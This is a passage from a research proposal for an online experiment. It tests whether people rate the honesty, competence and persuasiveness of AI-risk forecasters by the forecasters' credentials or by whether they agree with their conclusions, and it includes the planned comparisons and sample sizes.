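The three articles in each column would differ only in the description. Readers could believe either opinion from either author, since some people who work on AI safety give low estimates and some superforecasters give high ones.

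Afterwards, participants would answer separate questions about honesty, competence and agreement. They could give the chance that the author would publicly admit to having been wrong, as a measure of honesty, and estimate how many of ten yes-or-no questions about AI in the next two years the author would answer correctly, as a measure of competence. A small prize for the closest estimate once the answers were known would give people a reason to set loyalty aside, but it would require real authors with real forecasts. Agreement would be the change in the participant's own estimate, in log-odds. On that scale, a person who starts at 1%, reads the 10% article and ends at 2% has moved 29% of the way to the author's estimate.

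Comparing articles 3 and 4 would show whether skeptical participants trust superforecasters for their forecasting record or only when they agree with the conclusion. If it's the record, they should rate the worried superforecaster, who says 10%, as highly as the unworried one. If it's the conclusion, they should rate the worried one much lower. Comparing articles 1 and 2 would test the same thing for worried participants and alignment researchers. Comparing articles 1 and 3 would show whether the author's description affects ratings when the argument is the same.

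The study would need about 400 people per article, or 2,400 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a small difference between two articles. Comparing skeptical with worried participants would take at least twice as many people, which is affordable with an online panel of the public. The experts and superforecasters FRI studies are much scarcer, so a version for them would have to show each person several articles by different authors. Participants would probably guess what the researchers were testing, and some might recognize the authors' arguments.
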